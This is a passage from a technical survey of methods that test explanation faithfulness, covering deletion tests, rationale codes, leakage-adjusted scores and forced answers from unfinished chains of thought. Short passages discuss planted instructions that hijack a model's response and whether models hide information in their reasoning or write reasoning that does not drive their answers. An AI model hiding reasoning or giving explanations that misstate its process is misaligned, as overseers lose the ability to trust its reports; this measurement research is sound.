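The other remedy is to train a new model on inputs with the same parts missing, so that gaps are a normal part of its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, called this remove-and-retrain and used it to compare methods that rank the pixels of an image by importance. For each method, they replaced the top-ranked pixels with an average color in both the training and the test images, trained five networks from scratch, and measured the drop in accuracy, which should be large if the ranking is good.

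The need for retraining was clearest with random deletions. The standard network ResNet-50 labeled 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels with gray without retraining the network, accuracy fell to 0.5%, close to guessing among a thousand categories. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to label the photographs therefore remained, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images with so many gray pixels.

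They also built an artificial dataset with 16 input numbers, only four of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative numbers first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these numbers, as it should under a good ranking. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until they reached the informative numbers. On real photographs, several popular ranking methods did no better than random rankings in the test with retraining.

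However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that remove-and-retrain persistently favors blurry importance maps. Scattered missing pixels are probably easier for a retrained network to fill in from their neighbors than a whole missing patch, which would penalize precise maps.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the ranking. This is a serious problem if we want to know what the target model used. Suppose we delete *a* from the copying model's input and train a new model. It will learn to use *b*, which the copying model ignores, and get 90% of the outputs right. The drop from 100% to 90% makes *a* look fairly unimportant, although the copying model used nothing else. Retraining measures what a new model can learn to predict from the remaining input. Training the new model on the copying model's outputs instead of the correct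 answers would not solve this problem.

Carton and colleagues distinguish the "incidental" fidelity of a selection of words, which is how well an existing model does with it, from its "potential" fidelity, which is how well a model can do after training on such selections.

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, applied retraining to language models. They trained models with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch on Wikipedia articles. Each model predicted words after reading 512 tokens of earlier text, which they had altered in a particular way, followed by up to 512 tokens of normal text. They measured the share of the earlier text's usable information that the alteration destroyed:

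share lost = (loss with altered text − loss with intact text) / (loss without the earlier text − loss with intact text).

If the loss is 4.00 without the earlier text, 3.90 with it intact and 3.92 with it altered, the alteration destroyed 20% of the information.

| Alteration of the earlier text | Share lost, next 256 tokens | Share lost, following 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
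| Shuffle groups of three words | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle words within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Replace with still earlier text from the same article | 55% | 69% |

Deleting everything except nouns and verbs in the first range removed only 13% of the improvement that the text gave to predictions. In the second range, models trained with only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs predicted slightly better than those trained on the intact text. Deleting words can't add information, and O'Connor and Andreas suggest that the shorter text gave the models less opportunity to memorize their training data. The percentages in the second range are also shares of a small total, since distant text improves predictions only a little.

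They then trained one model on normal text, with some blanks included to make them familiar, and altered the earlier text only at test time. Shuffling within groups of three words again did little harm, but deleting words now hurt predictions badly, even when the same deletions had done almost no harm with retraining. So a model trained on text with deletions can learn to do without words like "the" and "of", but one trained on normal text does worse when they disappear. We need the test-time result to predict how an existing model will behave, even though it combines the effects of missing information and unfamiliar input. Both results measure how well the models predicted the words of real articles, not another model's outputs, so neither is recovery in the strict sense.

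### How much of a long context a model needs

Current models can read up to a million tokens, which raises the question of how much of this text affects a given output. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the shortest stretch of recent text from which a model makes the same prediction as from the full text. They gave three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the last 32 tokens of a passage and extended the stretch step by step until the model confidently predicted the right next token. They blocked the model from attending to earlier tokens instead of deleting them, so the remaining tokens kept their original positions. In passages of up to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough for 75–80% of predictions.

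This figure covers only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently from the full text, which are probably the easy ones. The search also stops at the first success, so a longer stretch of text could change the prediction again. Vakilian and colleagues ran a second version that doesn't use the correct token. It compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens with those it gives for the full text, and stops when the two sets are close enough. This stricter test of recovery required more context. With the tightest threshold, many shorter passages fell into two groups, one needing very little text and the other nearly all of it. The most likely token therefore often depends on the last few lines alone, while the probabilities of the alternatives still reflect text from much further back.

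Which parts of the input an experimenter deletes matters more than how much they delete. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, tested three Claude models and GPT-5.5 on BABILong, which hides a few simple facts about people and objects in long passages from books. He cut each text to a quarter of its length in two ways, by removing the middle and by removing only filler so that every relevant fact remained.

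| Model | Full text | Middle removed | Full text (second run) | Only filler removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 5.8% | 19.6% | 27.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 15.8% | 32.5% | 42.9% |
| Opus 4.7 | 71.7% | 28.3% | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1% | 30.8% | 93.3% | 95.0% |

When Arjmandi removed the middle, fewer than 1% of the texts still contained the facts, so the drop in scores is weak evidence about how models handle short contexts. Removing only irrelevant material did not significantly lower scores on this test or on one about following links in a network, but it did lower Sonnet's score on a test of recalling earlier conversation.

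Removing the filler raised Haiku's accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, so at least 8.3% of its answers changed, which means that text irrelevant to the question had been influencing its output. Accuracy stayed nearly constant for Opus and GPT-5.5, but individual answers may still have changed in both directions. Counting those changes would require comparing each answer with the same model's answer on the full text.

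### Predicting the effect of deletions

A context of 98 sentences has about 3 × 10²⁹ possible subsets, so nobody can test them all. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, instead test a few at random and fit a simple model, called a surrogate, that predicts the effect of the rest:

1. The target model writes a response using the full context.
2. The experimenter makes shortened contexts by dropping each sentence with a probability of one half.
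3. For each shortened context, the experimenter computes the probability that the target model would give the *original* response.
4. A linear formula with one weight per sentence is fitted to these results, and each weight estimates how much its sentence supports the response.

The formula predicts log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) rather than the probability *p*, because a sum of weights can take any value while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. A probability of 0.90 becomes 2.2, and 0.30 becomes −0.85. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it is why 32 shortened contexts were enough for an example with 98 sentences.

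Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the surrogate on new random deletions by comparing the predicted order of their effects with the actual order. They also deleted the sentences with the largest weights and measured how far the probability of the response fell. With two small open models, ContextCite did better on these tests than rankings based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. They then hijacked the model's response by planting instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first in more than 95% of cases. This is better evidence than the other tests provide because the experimenters already knew what had caused the output.

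Deletion can also find causes that a search for supporting evidence would miss. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement as a result, nothing in the context supports that statement, but deleting the misread sentence makes the model less likely to write it.

A linear surrogate can't represent every way in which sentences combine. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the model needs only one of them. An ordinary linear fit gives each a weight of 2:

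| Sentences present | Actual value | Surrogate's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | −1 |
| Either one alone | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 3 |

The surrogate correctly identifies both sentences as relevant, while deleting them one at a time would not. But it wrongly predicts that removing one of them from the full context will affect the response. If the response is likely only when exactly one of the two sentences is present (an exclusive-or pattern), both weights are zero and the surrogate misses both sentences. Checking its predictions on new deletions would reveal this failure.

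Other sources of information can hide a sentence's influence. When ContextCite examines a statement late in a response, the model still has access to the earlier part of the response, which may repeat the deleted information. The model may also have learned the fact in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), which adapts sufficiency and comprehensiveness to generated text, found that removing the selected sentences had a limited effect with every method it tested, because models can write plausible text from memory. In that case the output doesn't depend on the sentence, though the model may still have used it when it was present.

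*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) avoids unfamiliar inputs by running the target model only on ordinary, unaltered ones. It then trains a separate model to predict the target's outputs from any subset of the input's features. This predictor adds up one contribution for each available feature, and training hides features at random so that it learns to make reasonable predictions from the rest. A feature's importance is how much learning its value should change the prediction. The method needs no extra runs of the target model, whereas LIME uses 5,000 altered inputs per explanation by default.

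The drawback is that the method no longer tests what the target model does with the feature. Applied to the copying model, it would give the ignored bit *b* substantial importance, since learning *b* alone should move our guess from 50% to 90%. The predictor can even use features that were never part of the target model's input. Rawal and colleagues say that their method makes no causal assumptions, and present it as a way to find what predicts a system's behavior. In one of their examples, a system estimated a 30-year-old patient's risk of diabetes at 23.5%. According to their method, the patient's age lowered the estimate, while according to SHAP, a method based on altered inputs, age raised it. Both results could be right. If younger patients tend to have lower blood sugar, for example, knowing that a patient is 30 makes a low estimate more likely, however the system uses age.

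## Rationales and explanations that give the answer away

Researchers use deletion tests to look for important words after training. They can also build the search into the model, so that one network, the selector, picks out a few words, called the rationale, and a predictor has to answer from those words alone. Because the predictor receives nothing else, the rationale seems to show what the answer depends on.

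Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, tried this on beer reviews whose writers had also rated each beer's appearance, smell and other qualities. They trained the selector and the predictor together to minimize

cost = (predicted rating − actual rating)² + λ₁ × (number of words selected) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selecting and skipping).

The second term keeps the rationale short, and the third favors whole phrases over scattered words. The experimenter sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂ but never tells the networks which words are good reasons. When the model predicted ratings for appearance, it selected about 14% of the words, and 96.3% of these came from sentences that annotators had marked as describing appearance. Of the words chosen by an attention-based model, 80.6% came from those sentences. These figures show that the selector found the right topic,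 but not that it found the reasons for the rating, since a full stop in the right sentence would also count as correct.

### Selections that encode the answer

The same training rewards a useless solution. Suppose the selector picks a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. The predictor learns this code and gets every review right from a single character, so the training loss is about as low as it can be. But the punctuation doesn't explain why a review is positive or negative. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes codes of this kind and calls the problem degeneration.

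The predictor uses only the full stop, but the selector reads the whole review before picking it, so their combined output still depends on words like "delicious". If we replaced "delicious" with "awful", the selector would pick a comma and the output would change, even though the full stop is still in the text. Withholding the premise from every example avoids this problem, because a rule that is the same for all inputs can't carry information about any one of them.

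Something similar may have happened with real reviews. In one experiment in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Lei and colleagues' method tended to select color words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most descriptions of a beer's appearance began with its color, so the selector could have used some colors to signal good ratings and others to signal bad ones. Predictions from the selected words were 76.4% accurate, compared with 82.3% for a model given the full text. This only suggests a code, because a beer's color may also affect its rating.

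The proposed remedy is a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words that the selector left out. The selector then pays an extra penalty during training:

penalty = max(0, loss from selected words − loss from unselected words + *h*).

The penalty falls to zero once the loss from the unselected words exceeds the loss from the selected words by *h*. If *h* is 0.5 and the losses are 0.2 from the selected words and 0.3 from the unselected words, the penalty is 0.4. If the loss from the unselected words rises to 0.7, the penalty is zero. Under the punctuation code, "delicious" stays among the unselected words, so the complement predictor can predict the label well and the selector is penalized.

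The table below gives accuracy on descriptions of a beer's appearance, with about eight words selected from each. The "label-first" selector predicts the label from the full text and then uses that prediction to select words, which makes a code very easy to learn.

| Method | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from unselected words |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Selector and predictor | 81.4% | 74.6% |
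| The same with a complement predictor | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Label-first selector and predictor | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same with a complement predictor | 85.3% | 73.6% |

A model given the full text scored 87.1%. The label-first selector matched this, but the words it left out gave almost the same accuracy, and higher accuracy than the words left over from a random selection. The selector was probably passing on its own prediction rather than picking out the evidence. Adding the complement predictor lowered accuracy from the unselected words to 73.6%. That is still far above the 51.3% that a classifier reaches with no words, so much of the evidence remained outside the rationale, possibly because eight words are too few to hold it all.

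### Testing a selection with an independent predictor

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that the best solution for a jointly trained selector and predictor uses at most one feature per example, if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many input features as possible labels. Images of handwritten digits, for instance, have 784 pixels and only ten possible labels, so the selector can use a different pixel to signal each digit. Jethani and colleagues limited L2X, an existing method of this type, to one pixel per image, and it still identified 96.0% of the digits, compared with 97.8% for a model given the whole image.

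Remove-and-retrain does not catch this, because the retrained model can learn the code too. *Don't be fooled* (2023) makes the same objection. Jethani and colleagues instead train an evaluator, called EVAL-X, on random selections that keep each pixel with a probability of one half, regardless of the image. The evaluator gets used to missing pixels, but their positions carry no information about the digit. Given only the single pixels L2X selected, EVAL-X identified 11.4% of the digits, about as many as guessing would. That figure may be slightly unfair, since EVAL-X trained on images with about half their pixels and almost never on one with 783 missing. But the brightness of one pixel could hardly identify 96% of digits without a code.

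They then trained the predictor itself on random selections and trained the selector to work with it. This method, REAL-X, identified 93.8% of digits with its own predictor and 86.7% with the independent evaluator, so most of its accuracy came from the selected pixels themselves. Two radiologists compared its selections on 50 chest X-rays with those of three jointly trained methods and ranked REAL-X 1.08 on average, where 1 is best.

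A selection can also conceal an input that determines which other inputs matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. A heart scan is the most informative test if troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if troponin is normal. A selector can check the troponin level and pass on only the relevant image. The predictor can infer the level from which image it receives, so troponin never appears in the rationale even though every prediction depends on it. On three artificial datasets with an input like this, the jointly trained methods selected it 24% to 62% of the time, while REAL-X always did.

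Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition of these codes in terms of conditional dependence. A selection encodes the label if knowing which inputs the selector chose helps predict the label even when we already know their values. Almost every review contains a full stop, so finding one is no evidence of a positive rating, but under the punctuation code, learning that the selector chose it reveals the rating. Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations generated by a language model.

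### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

A written explanation can give the answer away more directly, by stating it. An observer who reads "so the answer is B" can predict the model's output without learning why the model chose B. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces a score, LAS, to measure how much explanations help an observer predict the model's output while controlling for this leakage.

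The observer is a simulator, a version of the language model T5 that they trained on the target model's outputs. During training they hid the input in some examples and the explanation in others, because otherwise the simulator relied too heavily on the explanation. They then had it predict the target model's output for each new example in three ways:

- From the input alone, which gives the baseline.
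- From the explanation alone. If this prediction is correct, the explanation counts as leaking.
- From both together.

A correct prediction scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The gain for an example is the score from both minus the score from the input alone, so it is 1 if the explanation corrects the simulator's prediction, −1 if it spoils a correct one, and 0 otherwise. Then

LAS = ½ × (average gain over leaking examples + average gain over non-leaking examples).

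Here are ten invented examples:

| Examples | Explanation alone | Input alone | Both | Gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Correct | Wrong | Correct | 1 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Correct | Correct | Correct | 0 |
| 9 | Wrong | Correct | Wrong | −1 |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

With both the input and the explanation, the simulator recovers 8 of the 10 outputs, up from 6 with the input alone, so the ordinary average gain is 0.2. The average gain is 3/8 = 0.375 over the eight leaking examples and −1/2 = −0.5 over the two non-leaking ones. LAS is therefore ½ × (0.375 − 0.5) = −0.0625, or about −6 percentage points. The explanations now appear slightly harmful, entirely because of example 9.

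Human-written explanations can produce a gain of −1. In one CommonsenseQA example, the question is when people buy more products, and the answer is "economic boom". The human explanation was just "being able to use", one of the wrong options, and with it the simulator's prediction changed from correct to wrong.

Human explanations gave away the answer to the simulator about 85% of the time in CoS-E, a collection of explanations for CommonsenseQA, and about 97% of the time in e-SNLI, a similar collection for SNLI. Hase and colleagues don't regard this leakage as a fault in itself, because a good explanation often makes its conclusion clear.

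They compared the human explanations with those from four models. In the table, recovery is the simulator's accuracy when given both the input and the explanation, and LAS is in percentage points. For the human explanations, the simulator predicts the human answers.

| Source of explanations | LAS, SNLI | Recovery, SNLI | LAS, CommonsenseQA | Recovery, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 98.4% | 14.7 | 90.1% |
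| Model that answers and explains separately | −15.8 | 93.7% | −7.1 | 81.1% |
| Model that answers, then explains its answer | 4.3 | 99.97% | −1.3 | 92.3% |
| Model that explains, then answers using the explanation | 0.6 | 93.9% | 3.8 | 82.2% |
| Model that explains every option, then chooses | 6.7 | 99.8% | 10.3 | 88.5% |

The model that explains every option before choosing did about as well as people, given 95% confidence intervals of roughly ±2 to 5 points. On CommonsenseQA, explanations written after the answer led to the highest recovery, 92.3%, but their LAS was about zero. The explanations that a model produced separately from its answers had strongly negative LAS because the non-leaking ones tended to mislead the simulator.

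Even a high LAS would not show that the explanation influenced the answer. The model that answers first can't have used an explanation it hadn't written yet, but on SNLI its explanations score the same as human ones. LAS measures how well an explanation helps someone predict the model's output, and an explanation can do that without describing how the model produced the output.

Hase and colleagues also tried training models to write explanations that help the simulator when it also has the input, but not when it has only the explanation. For one model on CommonsenseQA, leakage fell from 85.6% to 75.2%. LAS improved significantly in only one of four comparisons.

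### Human simulators and other models

Three of the researchers took the simulator's role on 600 examples to check whether T5 was a reasonable stand-in for a person. In 78% of cases, they agreed with T5 about whether an explanation leaked the answer. Most disagreements were over explanations that gave the answer away to a person but not to T5.

Agreement on the gain was weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.29. In 159 cases T5's gain was 1, but the human gain was 0 in 104 of these, often because the person could already predict the output from the input. People were better than T5 at predicting human answers but worse at predicting the models' answers. LAS therefore partly measures how much the simulator has in common with the target.

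The same human explanations and answers for SNLI scored 4.3 when Hase and colleagues used T5 as the simulator and −1.1 when they used RoBERTa-Large. Retraining with different random starting points also changed the scores. On CommonsenseQA, the model that explains its answer afterward scored −1.3, 0.3 and 6.3 in three runs. In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) argue that the faithfulness of a fixed explanation to a fixed model should not depend on which outside model does the checking. They propose using the explanation to construct a new hypothesis and asking the target model about it directly.

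### When nearly every explanation leaks

If 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% still determine half of the LAS score. In a test set of about 9,800 SNLI examples, roughly 300 would be non-leaking, and each would have about 32 times the weight of a leaking one. If every explanation leaks, LAS is undefined because there are no non-leaking cases to average.

The adjustment also leaves much of the benefit of leakage in the score. Within the leaking group, an explanation that only states the answer gets a gain of 1 whenever the simulator would have been wrong from the input alone. Examples 1 to 3 above could all be explanations like this. Averaging the two groups equally stops a large number of leaking explanations from dominating the score, but it does not show how much of the gain comes from stating the answer and how much comes from the reasons.

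Sorting explanations into leaking and non-leaking is crude as well. With three options, a simulator that learns nothing from an explanation will still guess the model's output correctly about a third of the time, and the explanation will then count as leaking. Hase and colleagues also tried sorting explanations into as many as 100 levels of leakage, based on the simulator's probability for the output. LAS typically changed by less than one point, so the two-way split may matter little in their data.

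A finer scale of leakage would still not distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations by whether they leaked the answer and whether they added background knowledge:

| | Adds background knowledge | Adds none |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the answer | 6.7% | 44.8% |
| Does not leak | 4.8% | 43.7% |

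One question asks in which Spanish-speaking North American country you can get great coffee, and its explanation is that Mexico is one of the largest coffee producers. Another asks where to find a cheap book, and its explanation is "discount shop retail shop". Both explanations give the answer away, but only the first provides a reason. Explanations that gave the answer away were often informative in ECQA, which covers the same questions as CoS-E but has more carefully written explanations. People could pick the right answer from the explanation alone in 78% of the ECQA cases that Sun and colleagues tested, compared with 43% for CoS-E. In a separate sample, annotators judged that about 86% of ECQA explanations added background knowledge, compared with 30% for CoS-E.

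The 43% is much lower than Hase and colleagues' 85%, but the studies are not directly comparable because Sun and colleagues used a later version of CoS-E with five options instead of three, and let people answer "cannot tell". A trained simulator can also learn patterns that a person would ignore. Sia and colleagues point out that explanations of the form "A is a B" usually go with entailment, while "A is not a B" usually goes with contradiction. A simulator can learn to predict the label from whether the explanation contains "not", whatever A and B are.

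### Removing the leaked words

Jiang and colleagues designed RORA to measure only the part of an explanation that does not leak. It has three stages:

1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and the experimenters identify the words it relies on most. They use a small model because it is more likely to pick up shortcuts than reasoning.
2. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, while the correct label stays the same. The rewritten words therefore no longer reliably indicate the label.
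3. An evaluator learns to predict the label from the question and the explanation in all of these versions. An extra penalty during training pushes it to rely on whatever works equally well in every version, which should exclude the leaked words.

The score is the average of log *p*(label given question and explanation) − log *p*(label given question alone), which is the usable information the explanation adds to the question for an evaluator that has learned to ignore leakage.

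Jiang and colleagues tested the score on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts to answer. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the facts are that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people, and that people can ride horses. The researchers added the answer to these facts, or replaced them with a statement that gave no reasons.

| Explanation | RORA | Same score without the three stages | LAS |
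|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant facts | 0.115 | 0.121 | 0.024 |
| The facts plus "The answer is True" | 0.119 | 0.673 | Undefined |
| The question and answer combined into a statement | 0.043 | 0.505 | 0.131 |
| "The answer is True" alone | 0.038 | 0.673 | Undefined |

The facts had almost the same RORA score with and without the answer, and both versions scored well above the empty explanations. The restated question had a higher LAS score than the facts. On ECQA, where LAS was defined for every kind of explanation, explanations that only named the answer had the highest LAS score, 0.506, compared with 0.365 for the original human explanations. The RORA scores were 0.025 for explanations that only named the answer and 1.30 for the human ones.

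RORA also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human judges did, but its scores for individual explanations correlated only modestly with human judgments (0.36). The scores depend on how many words the first stage marks as leaks and how strong the training penalty is. When the penalty was very strong, the evaluator ignored useful reasons as well as leaks, and all the scores fell toward zero.

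A metric for explanations can be tested on explanations whose order of quality is already known. This test is demanding, and established metrics often fail it. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports such a test of five metrics. Two ranked the explanations reliably, one scored a randomly shuffled explanation above the intact one, and two systematically scored degraded explanations above faithful ones.

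RORA passes this kind of test, but its evaluator predicts the dataset's label. If the evaluator were trained on a target model's outputs instead, RORA would probably give low scores to correct explanations when the model's real reason is very simple. Suppose an SNLI model answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "nobody". The accurate explanation is that the hypothesis contains "nobody", but anyone familiar with the model could guess its answer from that explanation alone. RORA would probably treat "nobody" as a leaked word and train the evaluator to ignore it. LAS would also count the explanation as leaking and give it no gain, because the simulator could already predict the output from the hypothesis.

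## Forcing an answer from unfinished reasoning

Unlike an explanation written afterward, a chain of thought comes before the answer and may have influenced it, but the order alone doesn't prove this. The model may have been able to answer from the question alone and written out the reasoning anyway. Forced answering measures how much of its reasoning a model needs before it gives its final answer:

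1. The experimenter lets the target model reason to the end and records its answer.
2. The experimenter cuts the chain of thought at several points, for example after every sentence. One cut comes before the first sentence and leaves no reasoning at all.
3. After each cut, the experimenter adds the marker that ends the model's reasoning and the opening words of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is". The model then has to answer immediately.
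4. The experimenter compares each forced answer with the recorded one and plots the share of matches against the share of the reasoning kept.

Here the target model is its own predictor, and the view is the question plus the beginning of the reasoning. If the curve starts high, the model usually gives the same answer without any reasoning, and if it rises only near the end, the model usually needs almost all of the reasoning to reach that answer.

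### The original tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran this test and three others on a 175-billion-parameter chat model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). The model's chains of thought averaged four sentences, while current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, so the paper's numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

They summarized each curve by the area above it. If the share of matches rises in a straight line from 60% with no reasoning to 100% with all of it, the area is ½ × 0.4 = 0.2. If the model's answer never changes, the area is 0.

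| Test | Area, reasoning cut short | Area, mistake inserted | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (57 exam subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
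| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC, harder questions | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC, easier questions | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and both parts of ARC. Some agreement between the answers with and without reasoning is unavoidable when accuracy is high. A model that gets 96% of the easier ARC questions right with reasoning and 96% without it must give the same answer to at least 92% of them. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but its area is the second largest, so the reasoning changed many answers and introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected.

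For the mistake test, another language model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the target model continued from there. In one AQuA question, 30% of a population owns a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the target model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

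The other two tests checked for information that a reader would miss. Rewording the reasoning hardly affected accuracy, so the model probably wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots did not raise accuracy above the level without reasoning, so the extra computing time did not help by itself. Both tests measured accuracy rather than agreement with the model's original answer. In later work, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain of thought with a single "..." and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. This is almost the same as forcing an answer with no reasoning.

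Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model more often changed its answer after reasoning than a 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, changes were less likely both for larger models and for easier sums. The researchers describe the larger models' reasoning as less faithful. However, a model that can already answer a question is likely to change its answer less often, whether or not it uses the reasoning it writes.

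### Early answers in current reasoning models

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced several open reasoning models to answer after each sentence of their reasoning. For Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, they report that the forced answer changed in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens of reasoning on average.

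Forced answers often flip for a sentence or two and then flip back. On mathematics questions, Qwen3-4B's changed about seven times per chain of thought. Datta and colleagues treat these flips as noise, so they also computed smoothed results, which count a new answer only after it has lasted for several sentences in a row. This reduced the average to 1.6 changes. The smoothed results differ greatly between tasks:

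| Task | Queries where the answer never changed | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 867 |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 23.5% | 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 107 |
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8% | 856 |

The 32% therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Choosing a tool made up 1,000 of the 3,500 queries, and the forced answer changed in about 43% of the others. The 760-token figure is close to the plain average of the last column, 756, whereas the unsmoothed numbers average 549. These averages also seem to exclude queries where the answer never changed. If they included those queries, nearly all the reasoning about tools would count as coming after the last change, but Datta and colleagues put it at 57%. If the averages do exclude them, the 856 tokens in the last row come from only about a dozen queries.

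The study's title fits tool choice much better than mathematics. When Qwen3-4B had to answer without any reasoning, its accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and by 60 on mathematics.

An answer that never changes may also be a guess that the model never improved on. Datta and colleagues ran the test on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and the model answered 5.2% of them correctly. Even without smoothing, the forced answer never changed on 39.2% of the questions. So on at least 34% of all questions, the model began with a wrong answer and kept it.

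Other measurements confirm that models often write a lot after their forced answer has stopped changing. In *Settle* (2026), 84–88% of the chains of thought on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, reached a correct forced answer early and kept it, typically 19–32% of the way through. In *Concise-9B* (2026), 65–67% of the reasoning in chains that ended with a correct answer came after the forced answer had stopped changing, compared with 59% in chains that ended with a wrong one.

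### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tried to find the sentence that settles the answer. They forced the model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning and recorded its confidence, the probability it gave to the first token of that answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence that produces the largest increase in confidence. For example, if confidence is 0.10 with no reasoning and 0.12, 0.15, 0.90 and 0.92 after each of four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence, which raises confidence by 0.75.

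The tests covered three open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so it tended to jump rather than rise gradually. After the boundary, confidence never fell below the midpoint between its level with no reasoning and its level with all of it. Google's Gemma 4 usually reached the boundary after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

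Scalena and colleagues excluded from these results any case where the model was already right without reasoning or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. In the remaining cases, the model therefore did not have the correct answer ready at the start. Its confidence must rise a lot somewhere in the chain of thought, but most of that rise need not happen in one sentence.

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no influence on the answer. To test this, they changed some numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about AIME math contest problems by up to 5 in either direction.

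| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text matters more, though the comparison is uneven. In the first case the model received only the altered beginning, while in the second it received an intact beginning followed by an altered ending. More importantly, changing half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers. The model could have given those answers without the later text, but it still used that text when it was present.

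The wording of the reasoning is little help in locating the boundary. Sentences that open with "wait" or "but" are about as common after it as before it. The later doubts may not reflect any real checking, or the model may be checking its answer and finding no reason to change it.

Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the words they add to force an answer may themselves push the model to commit to one when it would otherwise have kept reasoning. The boundary therefore marks when the model would give its final answer *if forced*. They add that the text after the boundary may serve other purposes, such as adjusting the model's confidence or preparing it for follow-up questions.

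### Arithmetic worked out during the reasoning

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024, published at EACL 2026), Kudo, Aoki and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They gave nine models short chains of equations, such as A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, and asked for A. With three worked examples in the prompt showing how to write out each step, the models solved nearly every problem.

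They trained linear probes to read each variable's value from the activations, with a separate probe for every layer and token, rather than forcing early answers. In each of the nine models, the best probe for A was right at most 26% of the time before the reasoning began. In six of them it scored 17.8% or 17.9%, which is probably what always guessing the most common digit would give. During the reasoning, the best probe reached at least 93% in every model. B needs only one addition, and probes could partly recover it from the problem statement, with accuracy between 29% and 67%.

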